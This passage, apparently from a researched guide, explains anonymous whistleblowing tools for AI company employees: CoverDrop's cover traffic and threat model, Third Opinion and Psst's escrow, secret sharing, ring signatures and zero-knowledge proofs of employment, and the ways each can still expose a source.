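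The opening screen is also the same for everyone. It offers only "Get started" and "Check your message vault", according to the University of Cambridge. If someone forces the owner to enter a passphrase and it fails, the app displays a notice that the failure doesn't mean anyone has used the feature before.

On most phones the passphrase is three random words from a list of 7,776, which gives about 4.7 × 10¹¹ possibilities. That would be too few if an attacker could copy the file and test guesses on many computers, so the app makes each guess depend on a secret inside a protected chip on the phone. The chip takes about a second to respond, so trying every passphrase would take roughly 14,000 years. Hugenroth and colleagues estimated that only about half of Android phones had a suitable chip. The others use five words and a slower calculation.

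Messages waiting to be sent need separate protection. In the 2022 design, anyone who seized the phone at the wrong moment could see that a message was waiting and conclude that the owner had written one. The newer queue always contains eight messages, each with a tag that looks like a random number. For a dummy, the tag really is random. For a real message it is

tag = hash(sk, message)

Here sk is a secret key kept inside the encrypted file, and hash is a function whose results look random to anyone without that key. After the source enters the passphrase, the app can recalculate the tags and find the real messages. Without the passphrase, all eight messages look alike, but the app can still send those at the front of the queue and add new dummies at the back, because neither step requires the key.

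The disguise can fail if someone copies the phone's storage twice, because comparing the copies may show that the file's contents have changed. Hugenroth and colleagues assume that owners would notice the first seizure and reset the phone. The app also keeps its files out of phone backups, where an attacker might otherwise find older copies.

### What the threat model includes

Hugenroth and colleagues assume a powerful adversary who wants to know whether a particular person has probably been in contact with a journalist. Their example is an organisation that wants to retaliate against someone who exposed wrongdoing.

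| | The adversary can | Outside the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic | Watch everything a suspect sends and receives | – |
| Cloud services | Gain full access | – |
| Suspect's phone | Confiscate it | Taking it unnoticed, or controlling it fully with malware |
| Newsroom's servers | Seize them while they are switched off | Physical access while they are running |
| The news organisation | – | Trying to identify a source without consent |

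The assumption that the newsroom is honest matters more here than for SecureDrop. A source's messages arrive from the phone's ordinary internet address. The company that carries the newspaper's web traffic can see this address but can't tell real messages from dummies. The CoverNode can distinguish them, so anyone who obtained its keys and the traffic records could identify the sources. With SecureDrop, the newsroom never receives the source's address.

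Using Tor may not fix this for a source, because Hugenroth and colleagues advise newsrooms to generally block connections from Tor and similar networks to limit spam and deliberate flooding. They suggest that a future version could send messages through servers at several news organisations, so that no single organisation could link a message to its sender.

CoverDrop uses a conventional encryption method that a sufficiently powerful future quantum computer could break. Someone who had recorded the messages leaving each phone could then work out which were real, and therefore who had contacted the newspaper years earlier. SecureDrop's planned protocol is meant to resist such computers.

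The rest of the news app can also leak information. For example, a crash report might name the screen that was open. The app turns off crash reporting while Secure Messaging is in use, but The Guardian's public code page for the project, *CoverDrop*, describes leaks from other parts of the app as an ongoing problem with no definite solution.

### What changed after 2022

The Guardian and Cambridge changed several parts of the prototype before deploying it.

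| | 2022 prototype | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| When the app sends | Every hour | Shortly after each visit |
| Queue on a seized phone | Can reveal a waiting message | Real messages and dummies look alike |
| Journalists' encryption keys | Long-lived | New key every day, deleted after two weeks |
| Mixing server | Runs in a protected area of an Intel chip | Runs on a secured server, with chip protection planned |
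| Wrong passphrase | Deletes the stored messages | Shows a warning |

Hourly sending proved impractical because phones restrict what apps may do in the background. It also made sources wait and used data on phones whose owners had not opened the app for days. Everyone's app now sends messages after a visit instead, so the new schedule gives an observer no extra information.

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues had seen little benefit in changing encryption keys regularly, arguing that someone who obtained a source's key would already know that the source had used the system. Hugenroth and colleagues decided against long-lived keys because someone who later stole a device could use them to read messages recorded earlier. Changing keys daily limits how many messages one stolen key can decrypt.

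The change to the server, by contrast, requires more trust. The 2022 design relied on the Intel chip to hide the mixing even from someone who seized the server while it was running, although its designers knew of attacks on such chips. The 2025 threat model does not cover attackers with physical access to a running server. Hugenroth and colleagues still planned to add the chip-based protection, but noted that it would make a failed server harder to recover.

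### The 2024 audit

Before the launch, six auditors from the security company 7ASecurity spent 44 working days testing CoverDrop. Their *Pentest Report* (2024) lists seven medium-severity vulnerabilities and none rated high or critical. One vulnerability let a person holding an unlocked Android phone reopen a conversation hours later without entering the passphrase. The developers fixed this during the audit.

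The auditors tested sample apps, not The Guardian's own, and the journalists' app was not yet available. They recommended more testing of anonymity and deniability, the two properties that matter most to a source. They thought flooding the server with messages might still expose a sender under unusual conditions.

### Results so far

The Guardian said in September 2025 that its app had one million daily users. Daily users matter more than total downloads because the app sends no cover traffic from phones where nobody opens it. If each user opened the app twice a day, as Hugenroth and colleagues assume in their example, the CoverNode would receive about 167,000 messages an hour (1,000,000 × 2 × 2 / 24). With their example settings, that is enough to publish a batch every hour on average, though batches might take longer at night.

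In March 2026 Luke Hoyland, who leads the newspaper's software teams for investigations and reporting, told Tobitt that the tips were of "much higher quality" than those from any other channel. He said they had led to many stories, some on the front page. A surprising number came from the United States and Australia, although the app is most popular in the UK and Europe.

The newspaper gave no examples, because naming a story might help someone identify its source. That is a good reason, since an employer who knew which channel a source had used could look for people with the app. But outsiders can't check the claim, and Hoyland's team helped build the system. The newspaper also didn't publish the number of tips or of the stories that came from them.

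Even if the tips are better, anonymity may not be the main reason. The app gives instructions and examples for writing a useful tip, and one of its designers told Tobitt that messages often follow the suggested template. A newspaper could add similar instructions to any channel. Hoyland also credited the setup process, which takes enough effort to discourage spammers. The quality of the tips also does not show how well the system hides the people who send them.

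The instructions can also put a source at risk. The Guardian advises sources to include names, locations and dates, and its example begins with the writer's department and section. These details could expose the source if the journalist publishes them or repeats them to the employer.

### Adoption by other newsrooms

The code has been public since 2025, and any news organisation may use it. Tobitt reported in March 2026 that several had copied it and some were discussing it with The Guardian, but that none was believed to have adopted it. No other newsroom is publicly known to have done so since.

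A small publication would struggle to provide enough cover traffic. If an AI news site had an app with 10,000 daily users who behaved like those in the example, it would receive about 1,700 messages an hour and need 60 hours to collect 100,000. It could publish smaller batches more often, but then each source would hide among fewer people. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues suggested that newsrooms could share their mixing servers, so that small ones would benefit from larger ones' traffic.

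A regulator would face the same problem more severely, because CoverDrop needs an app that many people open regularly for innocent reasons, and few people would use a regulator's app every day.

### What it offers an AI company employee

An employee with the app on a personal phone can contact a journalist without using Tor or revealing a phone number. Even on the office wireless network, the messages look like traffic from any other Guardian reader's app. Using mobile data would keep them off the employer's network.

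The employer may still find it useful to know who has the app. In a June 2025 online discussion of *CoverDrop*, one participant pointed out that after The Guardian published a story, an investigator could ask who had access to the information and which of those people had the app. The project's technical lead agreed that a very small anonymity set was "tricky regardless of the technology used".

Suppose that 60 of a company's 3,000 employees opened the document behind a story, and that 150 employees have the Guardian app. If having the app and opening the document were unrelated, about three of the other 59 people who opened it would also have the app, so the source would be one of roughly four suspects. In the earlier example, where 15 employees had used Tor at the office, the source would probably have been the only suspect. The app therefore provides better cover than Tor in this case,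 but far less than one might expect from its million daily users.

The employer would also have to find out who has the app, which is difficult if employees use their own phones away from the office network. An employee who has read The Guardian on the app for years has a better explanation for having it than one who installed it the week before the story. Hoyland thinks many people probably download the app to contact the newspaper; for them, the app store's record of the download may be a clue.

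Using a work phone would remove much of this protection. The technical lead advised against it and promised to make the app's warning clearer. Sources can also leave traces while preparing to contact a newsroom, and SecureDrop's *Warning sources against using AI chatbots* (September 2026) advises them not to use chatbots or logged-in search engines at that stage. As with disguising a draft, the risk is greatest for an employee who uses their own company's chatbot.

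The system can't carry documents or photographs. The employee could describe the failed tests in a message, but would have to send the test report by post or through SecureDrop. The journalist can first explain how to do this safely. The company's access log would still list the employee among the report's readers.

After a few messages, the journalist will often suggest moving to Signal or a phone call because replies through the app are slow. If the source switches, the app's cover traffic no longer hides the contact. The journalist will usually also want to know who the source is, or at least confirm that the source works at the company.

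## Third Opinion and Psst: services for people inside AI companies

Employees who are worried about a practice may not know whether it is dangerous or normal for the industry, or whether any colleague shares their worry. Third Opinion lets people at AI companies put questions anonymously to outside experts. Psst offers people in technology companies and government a lawyer, and can hold a report until somebody else files a similar one. Neither service requires its users to go public.

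### Asking a question through Third Opinion

Third Opinion belongs to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which began in early 2024 as OAISIS. According to AIWI's *About Us*, the German nonprofit Whistleblower Netzwerk hosts the project, and several of the people who run it are volunteers.

AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains its process with a fictional employee, Tom, whose company does not publish its evals (tests of what its models can do). Tom suspects that this is inadequate for a company of its size, but he may be overreacting, and he does not want to reveal the practice to outsiders.

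1. On his own computer, Tom opens a form that works only over Tor and asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" The form runs on AIWI's own GlobaLeaks server in Germany. He gets a login code and, as with SecureDrop, has to keep checking for replies.
2. AIWI's staff arrange a call through anonymous calling software. Tom keeps his camera off and does not give his name. Together they rewrite the question.
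3. Tom suggests two independent researchers and AIWI suggests a third. They see the question only after agreeing not to pass it on or reveal that it came through Third Opinion.
4. Over about three weeks AIWI collects their answers, posts them in the tool and relays any follow-up questions.
5. Tom uses the advice to persuade his team to change its policy. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

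If the answers had confirmed Tom's fears, AIWI could have referred him to an organisation whose lawyers can hear the confidential details.

### Leaving out the confidential details

Tom's first question suggests that his own lab does not publish its evals. The rewritten question is what should determine whether a lab publishes them, when it should not, and what leading labs have done so far. Anyone in the industry might ask that, and Tom can then apply the answers to facts he has not shared with anyone.

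AIWI suggests a similar question about which terms would be unusual or possibly illegal in an agreement not to criticise an employer, especially an exit agreement that affects vested shares. Someone leaving OpenAI in early 2024 could have asked this without naming the company, but a colleague who had seen its exit agreement might well have recognised the company from the question.

AIWI tells users to consider whether a knowledgeable teammate who read the question could work out who had asked it. Within that limit, it wants questions to be as specific as possible, since vague questions get generic answers. Suppose a company's model has failed nine of 14 safety tests. "How many failed tests should delay a release?" doesn't identify the model, but the experts can say little without knowing what the tests measure. If the user instead asks "Is it acceptable to release a model that failed nine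 of 14?", anyone who knows the figure would recognize the model. Follow-up questions increase the risk of identification, because several details that are harmless separately can together point to a single project.

To hide their writing style, AIWI recommends that users rewrite the question with a language model running on their own computer.

### What the experts and AIWI learn

The experts learn the wording of the question and that somebody asked it through Third Opinion, but not the person's name or employer. A specialist who knows many people in the field might still guess. The experts may use the question in their own research if nobody could tell where the idea came from.

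AIWI learns more, because its staff hear the person's voice, see the original question and every follow-up, and know which experts the person suggested. They also ask what type of organisation the person works for, to help them choose independent experts, but without the company's name they cannot be sure that an expert has no ties to it. The person can reduce this risk by refusing any expert whose identity AIWI will not reveal.

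AIWI warns in its *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, that conversations about choosing one are not legally privileged and might come out in later court proceedings. Third Opinion's users must also get privileged advice elsewhere. Their main protection against a court order is that AIWI has little to hand over, provided they have left out confidential facts and AIWI has deleted old conversations.

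Following good advice can also create a new trace. Once Tom has argued at a team meeting for publishing evals, his colleagues know that he cares about the subject. If a regulator later receives an anonymous complaint about unpublished evals, Tom will be an obvious suspect.

### Psst's digital safe

Psst opened its online "safe" on 20 January 2025. The user describes the concern in detail and chooses whether Psst's lawyers can read it at once or it stays encrypted until a similar deposit arrives. Psst also lists a private option for people who only want a dated record to use later, but GIJN reported that this option was not yet working when it tested the safe.

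Users can tag a deposit with the organisation, the department and the type of concern. Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand. If two deposits seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check, then contacts each person separately to discuss their legal options. Neither person learns who the other is or what the other wrote.

TIME reported when the safe launched that a lawyer at Psst holds the decryption key. An opponent could sue to obtain it. The encryption should stop a thief who copies the stored files from reading them, but only Psst's own rules stop its lawyers from reading a deposit before there is a match.

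Psst relies on attorney-client privilege, which generally protects confidential communications with a lawyer from disclosure in court when the person is seeking legal advice. Anyone who asks Psst to contact them, whether immediately or after a match, therefore has to confirm that they want legal advice. TIME pointed out that privilege protects people only against opponents who respect the law.

| | Third Opinion | Psst |
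|---|---|---|
| What the user sends | A general question | A detailed account |
| Who reads it | AIWI's staff and the chosen experts | Psst's lawyers, at once or after a match |
| Legal privilege | No | Yes, according to Psst |
| Tor | Required | Recommended |

The safe is based on Hush Line, an open-source tip line that runs in a web browser and needs JavaScript for its end-to-end encryption. A compromised server could therefore send users altered code, which is the weakness that SecureDrop's developers hope to fix with WEBCAT. When the safe launched, users had to move to an app such as Signal for follow-up conversations.

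### The idea of an information escrow

Psst's matching option is an information escrow, in which an intermediary holds information and releases it only under conditions agreed in advance. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed this for accusations of sexual harassment and also discussed whistleblowing. The first person to complain takes the greatest risk, because others may not come forward in support. An escrow keeps the complaint sealed until enough others have named the same person.

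People who deposit a complaint do not know whether they are the first. If several describe the same behaviour, an investigator also has more reason to believe them, because they had not heard each other's accounts. This does not apply if they planned their complaints together.

Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where some professors harass between one and four students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain openly without an escrow, and that 15% of those who would otherwise stay silent would use an escrow that released complaints in pairs. The escrow raised a harasser's average chance of being investigated from 27.3% to 31.2%, even though 74% of the complaints placed in it were never released. For a professor with only one victim, the chance fell from 10% to 9.5%, because a few victims who would have complained openly used the escrow instead.

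The assumptions came from informal guesses by professors and students, so the figures only illustrate how an escrow can work. The case of the single victim still matters for AI companies, because if only one engineer has seen a dangerous test result, no second report will arrive, and waiting for one could keep the danger secret.

### An example with release at three reports

In an example with invented figures, 12 employees know that their company has suppressed a failed safety test, and each independently has a 10% chance of depositing a report. Someone whose report comes out alone has a 30% chance of suffering retaliation. The risk for each person falls to 20% with two reports and 15% with three or more, because the company finds it harder to dismiss them all as troublemakers.

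| | Chance that a given report is never released | Risk of retaliation if released | Overall risk to its author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report alone | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Release at two | 31% | 20% | 14% |
| Release at three | 70% | 15% | 5% |

With release at three, a report comes out only if at least two of the other 11 employees also deposit one. The chance of that is

1 − 0.9¹¹ − 11 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 30%

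The author's overall risk falls from 30% to about 5%. Reporting alongside others only halves it, to 15%. The rest of the drop comes from the 70% chance that nobody ever reads the report.

The result looks worse for a regulator waiting to hear about the test. The chance that at least three of the 12 will deposit reports is only 11%. Without an escrow, the regulator would have the same chance of hearing about it if each employee had a 1% chance of reporting alone. In this example, the escrow would have to make people about ten times as willing to write a report just to keep the regulator as well informed as it would be without one. If it made them 20 times as willing, the chance of release would rise to 44%.

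The escrow does not make the authors harder to identify either. The company still has 12 suspects, but if three of them wrote reports, each has a 25% chance of being an author, compared with 8% if only one did. If the company obtains the original reports, it also has three texts to compare with the suspects' old emails.

Lawyers can avoid part of this problem by writing one joint account that contains only facts all three people knew. In one of Psst's first cases, a group of former Microsoft employees disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies. Psst co-founder Jennifer Gibson told TIME that because they acted as a group, Microsoft could not immediately identify the source of the information and go after one person.

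### How Callisto splits the key

Callisto, a US nonprofit for survivors of sexual assault, runs the best-known escrow of this kind. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (*Callisto*, 2018) designed a version in which two reports about the same person unlock each other. It uses secret sharing, which divides a key so that one piece alone reveals nothing about the key.

Suppose the key is 7, the height at which the line y = 7 + 4x crosses the vertical axis. The first report contains the point (2, 15). Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so the key could still be any number. The second report contains (5, 27). The two points give a slope of (27 − 15) / (5 − 2) = 4, and following the line back to x = 0 gives 15 − 2 × 4 = 7. To require three reports before release, the designer can use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic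 in which a close guess gives no clue to the key.

Both reports have to use the same line, so each survivor enters an identifier unique to the accused, such as a phone number. A server helps turn the identifier into a random-looking value without having access to the identifier itself. The same phone number always produces the same value, and so the same line.

Rajan and colleagues also designed the system with subpoenas in mind. If a Callisto employee could decrypt the reports, a court could order Callisto to have them decrypted. The keys therefore go only to outside lawyers, who advise the survivors and can claim privilege. At Psst, the organisation's own lawyers hold the key.

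### Fake reports and higher thresholds

*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues) identifies two weaknesses in Callisto's 2018 design. The server that helps scramble the phone number learns who is filing a report, so an attacker who controlled it might guess from the timing who the report is about. An attacker could also submit a query about a particular person and, after breaking into the database, count the reports that named that person.

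In their alternative, several independent organisations share the data, and an attacker would need to compromise at least half of them. Each user chooses how many matching reports, including their own, must be released together. If three people choose thresholds of two, three and five, no reports are released. If a fourth person then chooses three, the reports with thresholds of two, three and three are released, while the one with a threshold of five stays sealed. Arun and colleagues suggest a high threshold for accusations against an employer, since one or two supporters may not offer much protection. But a higher threshold also makes it more likely that no report will be released.

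Any escrow is vulnerable to someone who files a fake report to see whether it matches another. A company could ask one of its security staff to deposit an invented concern with Psst. If a lawyer then called about a match, the company would learn that someone else had reported something similar, even without a name. Checking that depositors work at the company would not help, because the security employee does. A lawyer may notice that the story is false, but would have to do so before making the call.

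Arun and colleagues discourage fake reports by tying each one to a verified identity, which the receiving authority learns when the report is released. This makes reports confidential rather than anonymous, so their system would not suit a source who never wants to give a name.

### Matching without a human reader

Gibson told TIME that she wanted a version of the safe in which even she could not read a deposit until a similar one arrived. In 2025 Psst worked on this with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab. Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, describes their prototype, called the Rendezvous Protocol:

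1. The user's device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst, can read it.
2. It splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations.
3. The servers sort reports by company and type of concern. When enough reports match, each server sends its fragments to the recipient.
4. The recipient needs fragments from a set number of servers to put a report back together and decrypt it.

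One dishonest server could not release a report early. Even if enough servers conspired to reassemble it, they would have only the encrypted version. Psst would need the servers' help to read a report before a match, which it can now do alone. The lab also explored running the matching inside protected areas of computer chips, which let users verify what code is running.

According to the Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, the prototype matches two reports if they share the same company and type of issue. It cannot detect whether they describe the same problem. Two OpenAI employees who chose "AI safety" would match even if one was worried about cyberattacks and the other about a chatbot's advice to teenagers. Two people who had seen the same suppressed test would not match if one chose "AI safety" and the other "fraud". A lawyer can catch a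 false match after decrypting the reports, but nobody would notice a missed one.

Psst promises encrypted pattern matching only for "upcoming versions" of the tool, according to *Safe*, its public guide. Until those are released, users have to trust Psst's lawyers.

### How many people use these services

Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, 55 of them through the safe, GIJN reported. Its lawyers had found at least one match. Most people wanted to talk to a lawyer immediately, and the vast majority of new clients wanted to stay anonymous. One client, former WhatsApp head of security Attaullah Baig, did go public and sued Meta for allegedly ignoring serious security flaws. Psst helped him find a lawyer at no cost to him.

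Those 55 deposits came from the whole technology industry and government, so few companies can have had enough for a match to be likely. Callisto, which had a larger pool of possible users, reported matches for only 15% of entries in a two-year pilot. A frontier AI company may have a few thousand employees, and only a handful may know about a particular danger. Gibson responds that if one technology worker is concerned, others probably are too, and that more people will speak up once they can do so together. She acknowledged that Psst needed to make the matching option better known.

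Her first point is plausible for a company-wide practice, such as rushing safety tests, but less convincing for a single test that five people saw. Immediate legal advice would probably help those five people more than waiting for a match, and Psst's users seem to agree.

In its account of Third Opinion, AIWI does not say how many questions it has received or how many experts have answered. It says that outside specialists regularly test GlobaLeaks for security flaws, but these tests examine only the software. An organisation can still install the software badly or mishandle the information it receives. Neither AIWI nor Psst is known to have published an audit of its own system.

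### Depending on a small organisation

According to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025), Psst had five employees in August 2025 and was funded by a private technology foundation and individual donors. Jones also noted that companies still need good internal channels so that staff can get problems fixed without outside help.

With a small team, few people can read a report, but one careless or dishonest member can do a lot of damage. AIWI admits that it cannot guarantee anyone's safety. To protect people, it collects as little information as possible and isolates the computers on which its staff read questions. Gibson accepted the limitations that TIME raised, but argued that leaving insiders to act alone was riskier.

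A small organisation can also run out of money. In September 2024 Callisto announced that it would probably have to close unless it raised $1 million. It stopped accepting new accounts and warned that it would have to delete users' data if it dissolved without finding a partner to take over the technology. Donations saved it within two months, and Callisto then reopened its matching system.

If an escrow for AI employees closed in this way, every report still waiting for a match would disappear. Users could keep their own copies, but an employer might find the copies in a later lawsuit or on a device it manages.

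## Proving employment without giving a name

A regulator or journalist who receives an anonymous warning about an AI company needs some reason to believe it comes from an insider, since anybody can write that nine of 14 safety tests failed. But evidence that the writer is an insider may also help reveal who they are.

### Why journalists want to know who a source is

Hugenroth and colleagues learned from their interviews at The Guardian that a source may make first contact anonymously but rarely stays completely anonymous to the reporter. The reporter has to check the source's claims and, if these concern the source's employer, may need to confirm that the source works there. The interviewees all preferred to build trust by meeting in person.

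Trapp writes that a journalist should verify just enough of a source's identity to have confidence in the complaint, because a court could later demand the name. Sometimes a recipient only needs to know that the person works at the company.

In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the letter had over 450 signatures from verified current employees, about half of whom withheld their names. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the organisers said they had no ties to any AI company. An organiser who checks a staff badge or sends a code to a work email address learns who the signer is, so a signature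 verified this way is confidential rather than anonymous.

### Ring signatures

An ordinary digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed a message. Such a signature would prove that an employee wrote a report, but it would also identify the employee.

In *How to Leak a Secret*, Rivest, Shamir and Tauman (2001) proposed ring signatures, which let someone prove they belong to a group without identifying themselves. Their example is a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. The cabinet member signs the message using their own private key and the public keys of all the other members. The journalist can verify that a cabinet member signed it, but not which one. The other members don't have to agree or even know. Group signatures, an earlier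 method, needed a manager who could identify any signer, and the prime minister might control that manager.

Suppose the ring has four members, Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev, and Cara is the signer. Each has a public function g, which anyone can calculate but only its owner can reverse. The signature contains the four public keys, a starting number v, and one number for each person, x₁ to x₄. To check it, the journalist calculates yᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) for each person and tests whether

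E(y₄ ⊕ E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v)))) = v

Here E is encryption with a key derived from the report, so changing the report would break the equation. The symbol ⊕ means combining two numbers bit by bit. The calculation starts and ends with v, so it forms a ring.

Cara produces the signature as follows:

1. She derives the encryption key from the report and picks v at random.
2. She picks random numbers x₁, x₂ and x₄ for the other three, and uses their public keys to calculate y₁, y₂ and y₄.
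3. She works forwards from v through Ana and Ben, and backwards from v through Dev. Only one value of y₃ makes the two ends meet.
4. She uses her private key to find the x₃ that gives this y₃.

Someone with none of the four private keys could not complete step 4. Once Cara has finished, her number looks as random as the other three. Rivest and colleagues proved that every solution of the equation is equally likely no matter who signs, so even someone with unlimited computing power would have no better than a one-in-four chance of identifying her from the signature alone.

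Cara may later want to prove that she wrote the report. To prepare, she can generate the other people's numbers from a secret seed, which she can reveal when she chooses. But someone with a powerful enough computer might find the seed, and so might anyone who searches her belongings.

### Where the keys would come from

A ring signature requires a public key for every member of the ring, and the recipient must be able to match each key to a real employee. *Today’s Ring Signatures and Related Tools* describes the cryptocurrency Monero as the only visible real-world use of the method. It suggests using keys from Nostr, a system for social networks in which users control their own keys, but says few Anthropic or OpenAI employees are likely to join Nostr. It also warns that Nostringer, the tool for making ring signatures with these keys, has not had a formal security audit.

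If only five of a company's 3,000 employees published such keys, a ring of current staff could have at most five members. The company might also wonder why those five had published them.

Keys that people already use for something else would attract less attention. Many programmers have public keys on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and an existing tool can make ring signatures with them. The recipient would still have to check that every key belongs to a current employee, because if one of 40 keys belongs to somebody who left the company last year, that person may have written the report.

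In *Crypto-Book*, Maheswaran, Jackowitz and colleagues (2014) tried to avoid enrolment by assigning a pair of keys to every Facebook account. Anyone could look up a person's public key, even if that person had never heard of the system. Several servers each held part of the private key, which the account's owner could collect by logging in. Their Crypto-Drop prototype let a source sign a document with these keys before sending it through SecureDrop. With a ring of 100, signing took 0.56 seconds and checking the signature 0.38 seconds.

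Collecting the private key could still expose the source. If only one member of the ring had collected a key, and had done so the day before the report arrived, a dishonest server could guess who had signed it. Maheswaran and colleagues therefore let the source anonymously ask the servers to invite several people at once to collect their keys, in the hope that some of the others would do so. At an AI company, a batch of unexpected invitations might alert the employer.

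An employer could give everyone a signing key for ordinary work, so that having one would not arouse suspicion. But if it kept copies of the private keys, it could forge reports from its own staff. It could also identify who had signed a report with the linkable ring signatures that Crypto-Drop uses, though not with the 2001 kind. Linkable signatures show when two signatures come from the same person, which prevents one employee from posing as ten, but they also let anyone who obtains a private key find out which signatures were made with it.

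Some designs deliberately allow whistleblowers to be identified. Yu, Jie and Li (2025), in *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption*, propose a system that can trace "malicious whistleblowers". Its users would have to trust whoever decides which reports are malicious.

### Using a work login as proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An employee can use one to prove that they have an email account at a company without revealing the address. The employee does not need a new key, because the proof can use data that login and email systems already sign.

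StealthNote, a public message board, does this with Google work accounts. Lisa A. (2025), in *StealthNote*, and a technical note by mempirate (2025) explain the process:

1. The employee signs in with Google. Google returns a signed token, a short text that includes the employee's email address.
2. The token also contains a value chosen by the app, which ties it to the post. According to mempirate this value contains a temporary public key, whose private counterpart signs the post. Lisa A. describes it as a hash of the message, meaning a short code calculated from the text.
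3. The employee's browser creates a proof that it holds a token with Google's valid signature, an address at the company's domain and the right value. The token stays on the employee's device.
4. StealthNote's server checks the proof and publishes the message with the company's domain. Readers can check the proof in their own browsers.

The server never receives the name or email address, but it could log the visitor's IP address unless the visitor uses Tor. Google could log which account signed in to StealthNote and when, and could also see the value in the token. If that value were a plain hash of the message, Google could hash every published post and look for a match. Mempirate explains that zkLogin, a similar system for cryptocurrency payments, prevents such matching by adding a random secret before hashing.

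The employer is a greater danger because a StealthNote sign-in would probably appear in the logs for its Google work accounts. Google's *OAuth log events* explains how administrators of these accounts can see which employees use which outside apps. The log records each time someone authorises an app to access account data, and Google offers reports on these authorisations covering up to 180 days.

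Suppose six of the 3,000 employees signed in to StealthNote during those 180 days, and 60 opened the document that a post describes. As with Tor on an office network, an author who did both would probably be the only employee who had. The employer could then identify the author without finding any flaw in the proof.

### Using email as proof

Mail servers commonly add a signature called DKIM to outgoing email, which shows that the message came from a particular domain. Proving that you have a signed email from the company doesn't prove that you work there, because customers receive them too. The Applied Social Media Lab therefore gives the source a unique code, disguised as a grocery list, to send from their work account. The lab's server checks the signature and the code.

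The employer's mail system may keep a copy of the list and the address it went to. An investigator could learn what such a list looks like from the lab's published demonstration. The server that receives the email also receives the sender's address, so the source has to trust the server's operator not to keep that address.

*Blind Certificate Authorities* describes how a source can avoid giving the verifier their work email address. The source sends an email from the work account, and the verifier inserts a secret message into the encrypted connection without being able to read the rest. If the source can later repeat the secret, they must have been able to send email from that account. Varshney, Agrawal and Jhanwar continued this work, aiming to prevent the account's server from recognising the proof. Even if the email looks ordinary to the server, its time and destination may interest an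 investigator.

Another of the lab's tools uses LinkedIn, where people can verify a work email address for their public profile. A browser extension has an independent server confirm that the profile lists a verified address at the company, without collecting the person's name. If the source verified the address years ago, the employer has no new log entry to find. But the tool may also accept former employees, since the lab describes its email methods as proving "current or former" ownership of an address.

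The lab also built a tool that checks whether someone is connecting from the company's network, while hiding from that network that they are contacting Psst's server. The source would have to go online at work, and a visitor on the same network might also pass the check.

### What proof of employment adds

An employee who proves where they work can still be mistaken or lie. Suppose one in five messages that a newspaper receives about a company's safety tests comes from an employee, half of the employees' claims are accurate, and none of the outsiders' are. Proof of employment would raise the chance that a message is accurate from 10% to 50%. The company's own security staff could also prove their employment and send the newspaper a false report, as they could with an escrow.

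A ring of all 3,000 staff protects the source well, because the employer would have suspected someone on the staff anyway. But the signer could be an accountant who has never seen a safety test. A ring containing only the 40 members of the safety team would be more convincing but reduce the source's anonymity from 11.6 bits to 5.3.

The actual loss may be greater, because the source chooses the ring without seeing the access log. If 60 people opened the test report but only three are on the safety team, the smaller ring leaves the employer with three suspects instead of 60. It also gives the employer a list of 40 people to question, most of whom had nothing to do with the report.

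Context can completely undo the anonymity that a ring signature provides. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* includes a message that either the paper's writer or Edward Snowden must have signed. Readers cannot tell from the signature which of them signed it, but they will guess correctly from the context.

A second report can narrow down who the source is. Ring signatures of the type introduced in 2001 do not reveal that two reports have the same author, but the writing style or a reference to the earlier report might. Suppose the source signs one report as a member of the safety team and another as one of 200 people in the London office. If only eight people belong to both groups, anyone who links the reports knows the source is one of those eight. Using the same ring each time avoids this. Maheswaran and colleagues proposed having the system assign the groups, partly for this reason.

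These methods suit a petition better than a report of a suppressed test. A petition need not contain any secret facts, and its readers mainly want to know how many employees support it. Linkable signatures would let readers count each employee only once.

### Ordinary ways to vouch for a source

A source can show inside knowledge without cryptography. For example, they could quote a routine notice that the company sent to all staff, which a reporter could confirm with another employee. This protects the source roughly as well as a ring signature covering all staff, provided the notice carries no hidden marks and the reporter does not ask the company about it. But it is weaker proof, because an outsider may have seen the notice.

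Unlike proof of employment, a document can support the claim itself, but the access logs and possible markings described earlier could expose the source. A lawyer could instead check the source's badge or contract and tell the recipient that the source works on the safety team. The recipient then has to trust the lawyer, and in the United States legal privilege does not always cover a client's identity.

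A confidential meeting lets the recipient question the source, but phones and cameras may record that the two met.

| Evidence | What it shows | Who could learn the name from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ring signature by all staff | Employment | Nobody, if collecting the key leaves no trace |
| StealthNote post | A work account | Google and the employer, from sign-in records |
| Notice sent to all staff | Probably employment | Nobody, if it is unmarked |
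| Internal document | Access, and often the truth of the claim | Employer, from logs or markings |
| Lawyer's word | Whatever the lawyer checked | Lawyer |
| Confidential meeting | Employment and knowledge | Recipient |

### When a regulator acts on the report

A regulator with the power to inspect a company can check a claim without knowing who made it. But Richter and Kusner (2026) point out in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* that the inspection may expose the source. If regulators inspect soon after a suppressed test that only a few people knew about, the company can guess that one of them reported it.

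Richter and Kusner suggest adding randomness to the choice of whom to inspect, so that an inspection might have happened even without a report. Any single report may change the probability of any set of inspection outcomes by at most a number δ. If δ is 0.1 and the company initially thinks there is an even chance that a particular report exists, then after watching all the inspections it can correctly guess whether the report exists at most 55% of the time.

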